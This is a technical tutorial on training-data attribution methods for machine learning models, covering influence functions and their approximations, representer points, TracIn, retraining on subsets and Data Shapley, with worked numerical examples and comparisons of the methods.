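The factor $\sigma(-y\theta^T x)$ comes from the training gradient and equals the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. A training example whose label has a probability of 0.99 gets a factor of 0.01, and one whose label has a probability of 0.1 gets 0.9. All else equal, the badly fitted example has ninety times the influence, so a few outliers or wrong labels can dominate the parameters. The factor cannot exceed 1, but the residual that replaces it in least squares is unbounded. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that one outlier can therefore shift a least-squares fit arbitrarily far.

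The corresponding factor from the test gradient is the same for every training example, so it scales all the scores for one test example without changing their order. If the model already gives the test label a probability of 0.999, every score will be tiny. This matters when comparing raw scores across test examples.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other examples: where they pin the parameters down tightly, one more example changes little, and where they leave the parameters loose, it can change a lot. It can also reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a model has two inputs, a pair of neighbouring pixels that usually light up together, and the Hessian is

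$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The loss on the other examples rises sharply when the sum of the two weights changes, but hardly at all when their difference changes. Upweighting a training image with label $+1$ and pixel values $(1, 2)$ moves the parameters in proportion to $H^{-1}x = (-1.67, 3.33)$, which lowers the weight on the first pixel and raises the weight on the second. The prediction for a test image with label $+1$ and pixel values $(1, 0)$ depends only on the first weight, so the model now gives the correct label a lower probability. The training image is therefore harmful to this test image, even though both have the same label and a nonzero first pixel.

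### Ones, sevens and nearest neighbours

Before influence functions, researchers commonly looked for relevant training examples among the test image's nearest neighbours in pixel space. If all image vectors have the same norm, the nearest neighbour is the training image $x$ with the largest inner product $x^T x_{\text{test}}$. The influence formula for logistic regression also contains an inner product, but it places the inverse Hessian between the two vectors and multiplies the result by the two probability factors.

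Koh and Liang tested how much these additions matter. They trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and chose a test image of a 7. They then compared each training image's full score with versions that omitted the training-loss factor, the inverse Hessian, or both. Without the training-loss factor, many images that the model already fitted well seemed influential even though their full scores were close to zero. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so no two images have a negative inner product. This was wrong, since many of the harmful images were 7s. Removing both terms left only a scaled inner product, which tracked the full score poorly.

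One of the harmful 7s is quite different from the test image by the model's measure. Training on it makes the model less confident that the test image is a 7, for much the same reason as in the two-pixel case. Ranking by pixel distance cannot find such an image because it scores each training image only by its similarity to the test image and takes the sign of its influence from its label.

This comparison used the full influence score as its reference, so the plots show only that the terms change the result. The evidence that the full formula is accurate for such models comes from separate tests against retraining, where it did well for logistic regression.

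### The five points again

The regression on (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6), (4, 8) and (5, 1) shows what the straight-line step costs. With squared loss, the gradient for case $i$ is $-2e_i x_i$ and the Hessian is $\frac{2}{n}X^TX$, so the estimated change in the coefficients when the case goes is

$$\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i, \hat{\beta}) = -(X^TX)^{-1}x_i\, e_i.$$

For the fifth point, this moves the intercept from 3.6 to 2.16 and the slope from 0.2 to 0.92. The prediction at $x = 5$ rises by 2.16, but the true increase is 5.4. The derivative with respect to the weight $w$ gives the same shortfall.

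It comes from the term that the derivation discarded, $\epsilon\nabla^2 L(z, \hat{\theta})\Delta$. Removing a case also removes its contribution to the Hessian, and the remaining cases resist less than the full set did. If we keep the term and set $\epsilon = -1/n$, then $X^TX$ becomes $X^TX - x_i x_i^T$, and a standard identity for matrix inverses gives

$$(X^TX - x_i x_i^T)^{-1}x_i = \frac{(X^TX)^{-1}x_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

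This restores the exact deletion formula and explains why the first-order estimate is always the true change times one minus the leverage.

The chain rule adds a second error, because it also replaces the test loss with a straight line. Take two test examples at $x = 5$, one with target 9 and one with target 2:

| Test target | Influence score of the fifth point | True leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
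| 9 | −19.0 | −18.4 |
| 2 | +11.2 | +57.2 |

Both scores have the right sign, but the first is nearly exact only because two errors happen to cancel. The estimated move in the prediction is too small, and the straight-line approximation overstates how much the loss falls per unit of movement, since the loss flattens out as the prediction approaches 9. With the exact move of 5.4, the chain rule would have given −47.5. For the second test example, the errors add up, and the score is a fifth of what it should be.

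In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) apply the leverage correction to modern classifiers. They divide the parameter change for each example by $1 - h_i$, as Pregibon had done, where for logistic regression $h_i = \hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)\,x_i^T H^{-1}x_i$ and $H$ is now the Hessian of the summed loss. The extra computation is negligible. The correction matters most when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, because many examples can then have high leverage. On five datasets, including one of 1,800 images of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each, the ordinary estimates were typically smaller than the true effects of removing sets of examples, while the rescaled estimates were close to them. The two estimates agree under a strong penalty on large coefficients, because the penalty lowers the leverages.

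Rescaling does not solve the problem of outliers that hide one another, such as the duplicated bad point, because it still adds up the effects of single deletions. The guarantee that Rubinstein and Hopkins prove does not cover duplicates, because it requires different examples to affect the parameters in nearly unrelated ways.

### Altering an example instead of removing it

The same calculation covers a training example that somebody edits. Replacing $z$ with an altered version $z'$ amounts to removing weight from one and giving it to the other, so the estimated change in the test loss is

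$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta})^T H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(z', \hat{\theta}) - \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta})\big].$$

The alteration may be large, and it may affect the label as well as the input. For instance, changing the fifth target from 1 to 10 gives an estimated rise of 5.4 in the prediction at $x = 5$. This estimate is exact because targets don't enter the Hessian in least squares, so the derivation discarded nothing.

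If only the features change, by a small amount $\delta$, the gradients differ by approximately $[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat{\theta})]\,\delta$, the mixed second derivatives times the change. Koh and Liang collect everything that multiplies $\delta$ in the influence formula into a vector with one entry per feature of the training example. Large entries mark the features through which that example affects the test loss, which partly answers the complaint that a list of training examples doesn't show what mattered about them. Koh and Liang also used the vector to build attacks, since it gives the direction in which changing a training image raises the test loss fastest.

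### One solve per test example

Computing the formula directly is impractical for a neural network. With $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, forming the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$. For a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries and takes up four terabytes at four bytes per entry.

The score requires only the product of $H^{-1}$ with a vector, however, and since $H$ is symmetric, that vector can be either gradient. Koh and Liang chose the test gradient and computed

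$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta}).$$

Each training example's score is then $\frac{1}{n}\,s_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla L(z_i, \hat{\theta})$, so one computationally intensive solve is enough to score the entire training set. The method still needs the gradient of every training example, which takes substantial computation when the training set is large. Self-influence, where each training example acts as its own test example, requires a separate solve for every example.

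Finding $s_{\text{test}}$ doesn't require writing down $H$ either, because two solvers can use the product $Hv$ instead. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. An algorithm that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes it for one example in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient.

Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large systems of equations, finds $H^{-1}v$ without inverting $H$, by minimizing $\frac{1}{2}t^T H t - v^T t$. The gradient is $Ht - v$, which is zero exactly when $t = H^{-1}v$. The method would reach the exact answer after $p$ steps and usually gets close much sooner, but every step requires a pass through all $n$ training examples.

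The stochastic method, which Koh and Liang adapted from work on optimisation, looks at one random example per step. It rests on the matrix version of the geometric series, $H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I-H)^2 + \cdots$. The program starts with $u_0 = v$ and repeats

$$u_j = v + \big(I - \nabla^2 L(z_{s_j}, \hat{\theta})\big)u_{j-1},$$

where $z_{s_j}$ is a training example drawn at random. After $t$ steps it stops, and it averages $r$ independent runs to reduce the noise. The total cost for all the scores is on the order of $np + rtp$ operations. For a logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, Koh and Liang used 10 runs of 5,000 steps. That comes to 50,000 products for a training set of 55,000 images, less than a single step of conjugate gradients. Even one run, though noisier, picked out the most influential images. Later papers usually call this solver LiSSA, after the optimisation algorithm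 from which it came.

### When the recursion is slow or fails

The series converges only if the curvature is not too large. In one dimension with $H = 0.5$, the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. With $H = 3$, they are 1, −1, 3, −5, and they never converge. Multiplying the loss by a small enough constant fixes this and leaves the best parameters unchanged. If the constant is too small, however, the series converges slowly. With $H = 0.01$, the correct value is 100, but the total after a hundred steps is only about 64.

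A network's loss curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, but the same constant has to work for both. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put the number of steps in the thousands. Stopping early shrinks the answer most in the flat directions, where the inverse should be largest.

*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that the recursion is gradient descent on the same quadratic expression that conjugate gradients minimises, with the scaling constant as the step size. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, used this to replace trial and error with rules for choosing the recursion's settings. The step size should be about one over the largest curvature. The number of examples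 per step should be at least about twice the ratio of the sum of the curvatures in all directions to the largest curvature, because a recursion with too few examples may not converge, however small its average error. Their rules gave 100 images per step and 150 steps for ResNet-18, a common image network, and 200 tokens per step and 2,000 steps for the language model Mistral 7B. A single passage of text often holds more than 200 tokens, so the batch requirement is easy to meet for language models.

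### Damping and unfinished training

Most neural networks violate the assumptions because their losses are not convex and training usually stops short of a minimum. The Hessian can then have negative curvature in some directions, where more weight on an example would seem to push the parameters the wrong way. Koh and Liang ran into this problem with a small image network of 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 training steps. They replaced $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $\lambda = 0.01$, which is like adding a penalty for moving the parameters.

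Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to each curvature $c$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the inverse for a steep direction of curvature 1 shrinks by about 1%, while the inverse for a flat direction of curvature 0.001 drops from 1,000 to about 91. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore affects the scores, sometimes heavily. Too little damping can make a negative curvature's inverse larger in magnitude. For example, the same $\lambda$ turns a curvature of −0.02 into −0.01, which changes its inverse from −50 to −100. To make every curvature positive, $\lambda$ has to exceed the magnitude of the most negative one, which Klochkov and Liu note is not necessarily small.

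Later work mostly avoids the difficulty by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible. For logistic regression, whose outputs before the final $\sigma$ are linear in the parameters, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Hessian.

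Stopping short of a minimum is a separate problem, because $\nabla R$ is then not zero and the derivation cannot drop it. Koh and Liang argue that this is less of a problem if the parameters are close to a minimum. Suppose that, after $z$ has received its extra weight, the optimiser takes one Newton step, which moves the parameters to the lowest point of the local quadratic approximation. The leftover gradient contributes the same term, $-H^{-1}\nabla R$, to this step whichever example is reweighted. To a first approximation, only the influence term differs between examples, so their ranking by influence stays the same.

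### Losses with corners

Some losses do not have a second derivative everywhere. A linear support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s, uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ is the model's output multiplied by the label. The loss falls in a straight line until $s$ reaches 1 and then stays at zero. The second derivative does not exist at the corner, $s = 1$, and is zero everywhere else.

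Koh and Liang first set the derivatives at the corner to zero and applied the formula to the 1s and 7s. The scores were much too large. An example just short of the corner affects the model only until the model's output for it crosses 1. Because the second derivative is zero regardless of how near the corner the example is, the formula extends this effect indefinitely.

They then computed the scores with a smooth substitute,

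$$t\log\!\left(1 + e^{(1-s)/t}\right),$$

which approaches the hinge as $t$ goes to zero. At $t = 0.001$ its second derivative is 250 at the corner and under 0.05 at a distance of 0.01, so it does register which examples are close. The classifier itself stayed as it was, trained on the original hinge. With this change the scores closely matched retraining on the original loss, and they lost only a little accuracy when $t$ was a hundred times larger. Many neural networks contain units with a similar corner, and Koh and Liang suggest smoothing those too, for the influence calculation alone.

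### Later speed-ups

Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) reported in *FASTIF* that, for a text classifier with 14.7 million trainable parameters, finding the most influential of about 390,000 sentence pairs for one test example took over two hours. They shortened the search by scoring only the test example's nearest neighbours, measured in the model's internal features rather than raw inputs. They also used one example per step in the recursion and spread repeated runs over four processors. With 1,000 neighbours, the search took about a minute and a half, roughly eighty times faster.

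Restricting the search to nearest neighbours excludes many influential examples. The 50,000 nearest neighbours included close to 60% of the most influential examples, and the nearest 5,000 included about 20%. The fastest setting considers only the nearest 1,000, so it can find at most about 20%. Choosing neighbours is still much better than choosing at random (5,000 random pairs would include about 1.5%), but similarity is only a rough guide to influence, even in a space that the model has learned.

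*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) replaced the solver with Arnoldi iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian and uses the results to find the directions of largest curvature. The method does this once per model, then represents each gradient by its components along a few of these directions. Applying the inverse Hessian then only requires dividing each component by the curvature along its direction. The method ran three to four orders of magnitude faster than the recursion and made influence scores feasible for models of up to 300 million parameters.

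Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the directions of largest curvature count least in the inverse Hessian. Arnoldi keeps a direction of curvature 100, which has weight 0.01 in the inverse, and discards one of curvature 0.01, which has weight 100. Schioppa and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that errors in an estimated Hessian also grow explosively in the low-curvature directions. They judged influence scores largely by how well the scores identified corrupted training labels, which does not require accurate leave-one-out effects. Wang and colleagues compared scores with the results of retraining and found the low-curvature directions essential. Arnoldi may therefore be better suited to finding bad labels than to explaining a single prediction.

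Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review the field and recommend the damped Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. For large models they favour EK-FAC over the recursion. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two matrices of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion. The method then corrects the estimated curvatures along the directions these matrices define.

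Zhu and Cangelosi support their preference with an error analysis in which they assume that EK-FAC finds the correct directions and errs only in the curvatures. But its directions are also approximate, and further computation does not improve them, whereas the recursion approaches the right answer if it runs long enough. Wang and colleagues combine the two methods. They use EK-FAC to rescale the problem so that steep and flat directions become more alike, and then run the recursion, which now needs only hundreds of steps. On a convolutional network, they compared the predicted results of retraining on subsets of the data with the actual results. The rank correlation was 0.25 for EK-FAC and 0.6 for the combined method, with scores averaged over several trained models.

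## Three other ways to score training examples

The influence formula requires an inverse Hessian and assumes that training ended at a minimum. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed several scores that relax or avoid these requirements. Representer points divide a network's output among the training examples, TracIn tracks the loss during training, and two other methods retrain the model on many subsets of the data.

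### Representer points

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes two problems with influence functions. They were slow, taking about four and a half minutes on average to score the CIFAR-10 training set for a single test image. Also, for over 300 of 1,000 test images, every training image got a score of exactly zero, so the training images could not be ranked. When the network already predicts the correct label with high confidence, the scores are so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

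They therefore explained the network's output instead of its loss. The last layer of a classifier multiplies a vector of features $f$, the activations of the last hidden layer, by a weight matrix $W$. This gives one number per class, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose that training adds the penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ to the average loss, where $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. This is L2 regularisation. Once training has converged, the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero:

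$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i f_i^T + 2\lambda W = 0,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to its logits. Solving for $W$ and multiplying by the test features gives

$$W f_{\text{test}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \,(f_i^T f_{\text{test}}), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{g_i}{2\lambda n}.$$

Each logit is now a sum with one term per training example. Each term is a weight times the similarity between the training example's features and the test example's features. A training example's term in the logit for a given class is its representer value for that class. Without the penalty, $W$ would drop out of the equation and we could not solve for it. If training had not converged, the right-hand side would not be zero and the terms would not add up to the logit.

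Yeh and colleagues call positive values excitatory and negative values inhibitory. These terms describe the effect on a logit, so when a model predicts the wrong class, the excitatory examples for that class are harmful by the usual definition.

For the usual classification loss, the weight for class $j$ is $(1 - p_{ij})/(2\lambda n)$ if example $i$ has label $j$, and $-p_{ij}/(2\lambda n)$ if it has another label, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $j$. Badly fitted examples therefore get the most weight, as in the influence formula. But many networks set negative activations to zero, so the similarity $f_i^T f_{\text{test}}$ cannot be negative. In these networks, every training image labelled "cat" counts toward the answer "cat" and every other image counts against it. Koh and Liang got the same pattern with the 1s and 7s when they left out the inverse Hessian.

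The regression on five points shows how to read the terms. If we add the squared coefficients to the sum of squared differences, the fitted line becomes $\hat{y} = 1.81 + 0.68x$, and each point's weight equals its residual. The features are 1 and $x$, so the prediction of 5.19 at $x = 5$ splits up as follows.

| Point | Weight | Similarity to the test input | Representer value |
|---|---|---|---|
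| (1, 2) | −0.49 | 6 | −2.9 |
| (2, 4) | 0.84 | 11 | 9.2 |
| (3, 6) | 2.16 | 16 | 34.6 |
| (4, 8) | 3.49 | 21 | 73.2 |
| (5, 1) | −4.19 | 26 | −108.9 |

Representer values divide up the output of a fitted model and do not estimate leave-one-out effects. Deleting the fifth point and refitting raises the prediction by 4.3, not by 108.9, because the other points' weights shrink when they no longer offset it. The size of the values also depends heavily on the penalty. With a penalty a hundredth as large, the prediction barely changes, to 4.6, but the fifth point's value is about −9,400.

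Ordinary training rarely converges precisely enough for this, so Yeh and colleagues fine-tune the last layer afterwards with a more exact optimiser. This is fast because the problem is convex when the features are fixed. For a pretrained network, they fit a new, penalised last layer that reproduces the original network's probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuning took 7 seconds, and each test image then took a tenth of a second. The new probabilities correlated almost perfectly with the original ones.

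Fitting the new layer to the old network's probabilities removes the training labels from the calculation. The weight becomes the old probability minus the new one, divided by $2\lambda n$. If the old network recognised a cat in an image labelled "dog", the image will usually count as support for "cat". This could easily mislead someone who wants to know what a wrong label did to the model.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) objects that the method explains a refitted model rather than the original, so its explanations may be unfaithful, and that it can explain a prediction but not a loss. The near-perfect correlation partly answers the first objection, though two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) identifies a more basic limit. Representer values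 depend only on the final layer's features, while influence functions can take in the whole network. Representer values therefore give a training example no credit for teaching an early layer to detect fur.

### TracIn: following the loss through training

Pruthi and colleagues wanted a score that would not depend on convergence at all. Their method, TracIn, starts from the fact that training is a sequence of steps, each of which changes the test loss a little. Suppose that each step uses one training example. The ideal score of $z$ is the total fall in the test loss over the steps that used it:

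$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_{t+1})\big].$$

Every step counts toward some example's score, so the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in test loss between the start and end of training.

The one-parameter model with targets 2, 3 and 10 is small enough to work through by hand. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1 and uses the targets in the order listed. The test example has target 3, and its initial loss is 9.

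| Target | First pass | Second pass | Third pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24 | −0.10 | 0.79 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 4.26 | −1.18 | −3.12 | −0.04 |

In the first pass the 10 is the most helpful example, because the parameter is far too low and the 10 raises it the most. Later the 10 does harm by moving the parameter past 3. After three passes its total is close to zero, although its leave-one-out effect at the minimum is −3.75. The order of the examples also matters, because if the 10 had come first, its first step alone would have removed 8 of the 9 units of loss.

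The ideal score is impractical because somebody would have to choose the test examples before training and measure their losses at every step. The practical version needs three simplifications. A step of gradient descent on $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ changes the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$. If the step is small, the test loss falls by approximately

$$\eta_t\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t).$$

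The product is positive when both examples push the parameters in similar directions. When a step uses a batch of $b$ examples, the batch gradient is the average of theirs, so each gets its own product divided by $b$. Finally, instead of replaying every step, the method uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers routinely save during training. With checkpoints $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_K$ and learning rates $\eta_1, \ldots, \eta_K$,

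$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \nabla L(z, \theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_k).$$

This treats each example as if training used it once between one checkpoint and the next, at a constant learning rate. It leaves out the factor $1/b$, which doesn't affect the ranking.

The small-step approximation fails in the toy model, where it gives 7.6 instead of 4.26 for the first step on the 10. Learning rates in practice are usually smaller, which makes the approximation more accurate. For a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss at individual training steps for 100 test images.

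The paper recommends taking checkpoints from stretches of training where the loss falls steadily, and avoiding the erratic start and the end, where the gradients are tiny. In its test on digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did.

### Credit for what happened

Pruthi and colleagues deliberately designed TracIn to divide the change in loss during one training run among the training examples, whereas a leave-one-out effect compares that run with a hypothetical run without the example. Two copies of the same photograph can both have leave-one-out effects near zero, but TracIn credits each copy with the reduction in loss from its own training steps.

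TracIn ignores how removing an example would change later training steps. Without the 10, the toy model would have started its second pass at 0.92 instead of 2.74, and the second step on the 2 would have helped instead of doing slight harm. TracIn misses this because it keeps the actual training path fixed. Pruthi and colleagues mention an earlier method by Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) that does trace an example's effect through later batches, using Hessians computed along the way.

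The ideal version credits examples only for actual training steps, but the checkpoint version is also looser in this respect. It ignores the order of the examples, which its inventors consider an improvement because the order changes from run to run. It also gives a score to an example that was never in the training set, which they interpret as the effect the example would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint.

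The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, so optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step, need a different derivation. Misclassified training examples are another problem because their large gradients put them near the top or bottom of the list for many unrelated test examples. In a demonstration on text, Pruthi and colleagues filtered them out.

TracIn is easy to program, but it needs the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint. These gradients can be stored after compression by a random projection, and a nearest-neighbour search then finds the highest products quickly. A cheaper option, and a common one, is to use only the last layer. The gradient there is the product of the logit gradient $g$ and the features $f$, so the dot product of two gradients is

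$$(g_i \cdot g_{\text{test}})\,(f_i \cdot f_{\text{test}}).$$

This is the feature similarity from the representer formula again, with a different weight.

### Doubts about the last layer

Yeh and his co-author Pradeep Ravikumar later criticized last-layer scores, including their own. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argue that the last layer's features contain "shared logic", which many training examples use. These examples all change the same weights during training, often in opposite directions, so most of the changes cancel. Each change still adds a large number to some example's score. For example, the representer values of the five points include terms of 73 and −109 but sum to 5.

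To measure the effect, they trained a small convolutional network to sort news articles into four topics. For each part of the network, they added up the sizes of all the individual pushes and divided the total by the distance the parameters actually moved between checkpoints. A high ratio means heavy cancellation. Cancellation was greatest in the 102 bias parameters, the constants the network adds regardless of the input. Their ratio was 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the weights.

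| Layer | Average similarity of two examples' gradients | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.035 | 1,863 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 |

The similarity in the table is the cosine, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The results differ between early and late layers, and the third layer is slightly worse than the last. In retraining tests, removing the first layer's top-ranked examples changed predictions more than removing the last layer's.

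Yeh, Taly and colleagues therefore apply TracIn to the word embeddings, the first layer of a language model, which holds a vector for each word. Only the words in a text have nonzero gradients there, so the dot product of two texts' gradients needs only the words they share, which keeps the computation small even though the layer is huge. The score still reflects each word's context, because the word's gradient passes back through all the higher layers. Shared start and end markers also let the score connect texts with no words in common.

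They limit the criticism to networks in which every layer is trained for classification. It may not apply when developers tune only the last layer, or when the model generates text.

### Retraining on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, went back to retraining because they needed reliable estimates of the effects of single examples. They wanted to test a theory that networks memorise odd examples because each one helps with a few equally odd test cases. They defined the effect of $z$ on a test example using accuracy instead of loss, as the probability that a trained model classifies the test example correctly when $z$ is in the training set, minus the probability when it is not. As with the leave-one-out effect on the loss, measuring this directly would take millions of training runs for a training set of 50,000 examples.

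They reduced the number by leaving out many examples at once. Their procedure draws $t$ random subsets of the training set, each with $m$ examples, and trains one model on each. The score compares the models that saw $z$ with those that did not:

$$\text{infl}_m(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid z \in S] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid z \notin S],$$

where $S$ is the subset on which a model trained. Suppose that 4,000 models each train on 70% of the data. About 2,800 of them have seen a given photograph and 1,200 have not. If 90% of the former and 60% of the latter classify a test image correctly, the score is 0.3. The other examples vary at random in both groups, so their effects average out.

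Every model provides evidence about every training example, so the number of runs needed for a given precision does not grow with the size of the training set. Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}, \qquad p = \min\!\left(\frac{m}{n},\, 1 - \frac{m}{n}\right).$$

With 70% subsets, this gives a typical error of no more than 0.035 for 4,000 models and 0.049 for 2,000. The 70% share is a compromise, because larger subsets come closer to the full training set but leave fewer models that have not seen a given example. As a check, they ran the procedure twice on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 2,000 models each time. The two runs found 1,095 and 1,062 strongly linked pairs of training and test images, and about 82% of each list also appeared in the other.

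The method works with any kind of model and needs no gradients, but it takes a lot of computation. By their figures, training one CIFAR-100 model took about four hours on one graphics processor, so 4,000 models would take 16,000 hours. For ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, each model took about 50 hours on an eight-processor machine, so training 2,000 of them on one such machine would take more than eleven years.

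They tried to cut the training time by a factor of 720 by training one network on all the data, keeping its features, and retraining only the last layer on each subset. The shortcut failed, giving only 38 training images a self-influence above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The network had learned its features from every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer did not remove its effect. The accuracies fit this explanation. Last layers trained on 70% of the images scored 75.8% on the test set, as good as the network trained on all of them, while networks fully retrained on 70% scored 72.3%. This is separate evidence for the doubts about last-layer scores, since it comes from images instead of text and doesn't use gradients.

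### Data Shapley and the problem of duplicates

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, started from a different question, how to pay people fairly for the data they contribute. They rejected the leave-one-out effect as unfair and borrowed Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a group's gains among its members. Ruoxi Jia and colleagues also proposed applying this rule to data in 2019. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) reports that the method is increasingly seen as a standard tool for judging data quality.

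Leave-one-out effects can seem unfair when a training set contains duplicates. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.5 with no data and 0.7 with either or both of two identical examples. Deleting one copy leaves the accuracy at 0.7, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of 0, though together they raised the accuracy by 0.2. An example's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings when the examples are added one at a time in random order. Whichever copy is added first raises the accuracy by 0.2, and the other adds nothing. Each copy comes first half the time, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1.

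In general, write $V(S)$ for the performance of a model trained on the subset $S$ of the training set $D$. The value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of each size, so the formula averages the improvement within each size and then across sizes. The paper's appendix gives the constant as $1/n!$, but the average over arrival orders requires $1/n$. To explain one prediction, $V$ can be minus the loss on a single test example.

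Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula with three conditions. An example that never changes the performance of any subset should be worth nothing. Two examples that always make the same difference should be worth the same. If the performance measure is the sum of two others, an example's value should be the sum of its values under those two. Their claim that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant, meets all three conditions is wrong as stated, because the leave-one-out effect meets them too. Shapley's theorem also requires the values to add up to the whole gain. Leave-one-out effects fail this condition, since the two copies get a total of 0 when there is 0.2 to share. The condition is natural for dividing a sum of money, but less so when someone only wants to know which examples to inspect.

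Subsampling falls between the two in the duplicate case. In a large training set, a 70% subset lacks the other copy about 30% of the time, so each copy scores about $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. With subsets of half the data, each would score 0.1. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of subset. Feldman and Zhang incorrectly say that it averages over all subsets equally, which is their reason for calling their score with half-size subsets closely related to it. An equal average over subsets is the Banzhaf value, which Deng and colleagues list as a separate method. The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree for two copies but not for three, where each copy has a Shapley value of 0.067 and a Banzhaf value of 0.05.

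Paying suppliers by Shapley value also lets them gain by submitting duplicates. If one of the two suppliers secretly submits the record twice, making three copies in total, that supplier's share rises from 0.1 to 0.133, and the honest supplier's falls to 0.067.

The exact formula requires a trained model for every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added example. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders of the examples. For each order, they add the examples one at a time, retrain after each, and record the improvement. They then average each example's results over many orders. Examples added late usually change performance little, so they stop going through an order once performance is within the noise of the full model's, and record zero for the rest. A faster variant for neural networks takes a single gradient step on each example instead of retraining, and records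 the change in performance. This is close to the ideal TracIn score for one pass through the data, but averaged over orders so that an example's score doesn't depend on whether it happened to come first.

Even so, most of their experiments used a few thousand examples or fewer and fairly simple models. The values also hold only for one learning algorithm, one performance measure and one training set. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls reliance on a fixed dataset a fundamental limitation because new data require recomputing every value. The paper builds on a version that averages an example's value over datasets drawn from the same source. Ghorbani and Zou did not propose paying people exactly these amounts, partly because the formula ignores matters such as privacy.

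| Score | What it estimates | What it assumes | What must be stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representer value | An example's share of a logit, through the last layer | An L2 penalty on the last layer, trained to convergence | The final model, and each example's features and weight |
| TracIn | The fall in test loss from the steps that used the example | Small steps of gradient descent, well-chosen checkpoints | Several checkpoints and their learning rates |
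| Subsampling | The average change in accuracy on a test example when the example joins a random subset | Enough models trained with and without each example | The members of each subset, and the models or their test results |
| Data Shapley | The average gain in performance when the example joins subsets of every size | A fixed performance measure, enough sampled orders | A running average for each example |

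## Reading the influential examples behind image and tabular predictions

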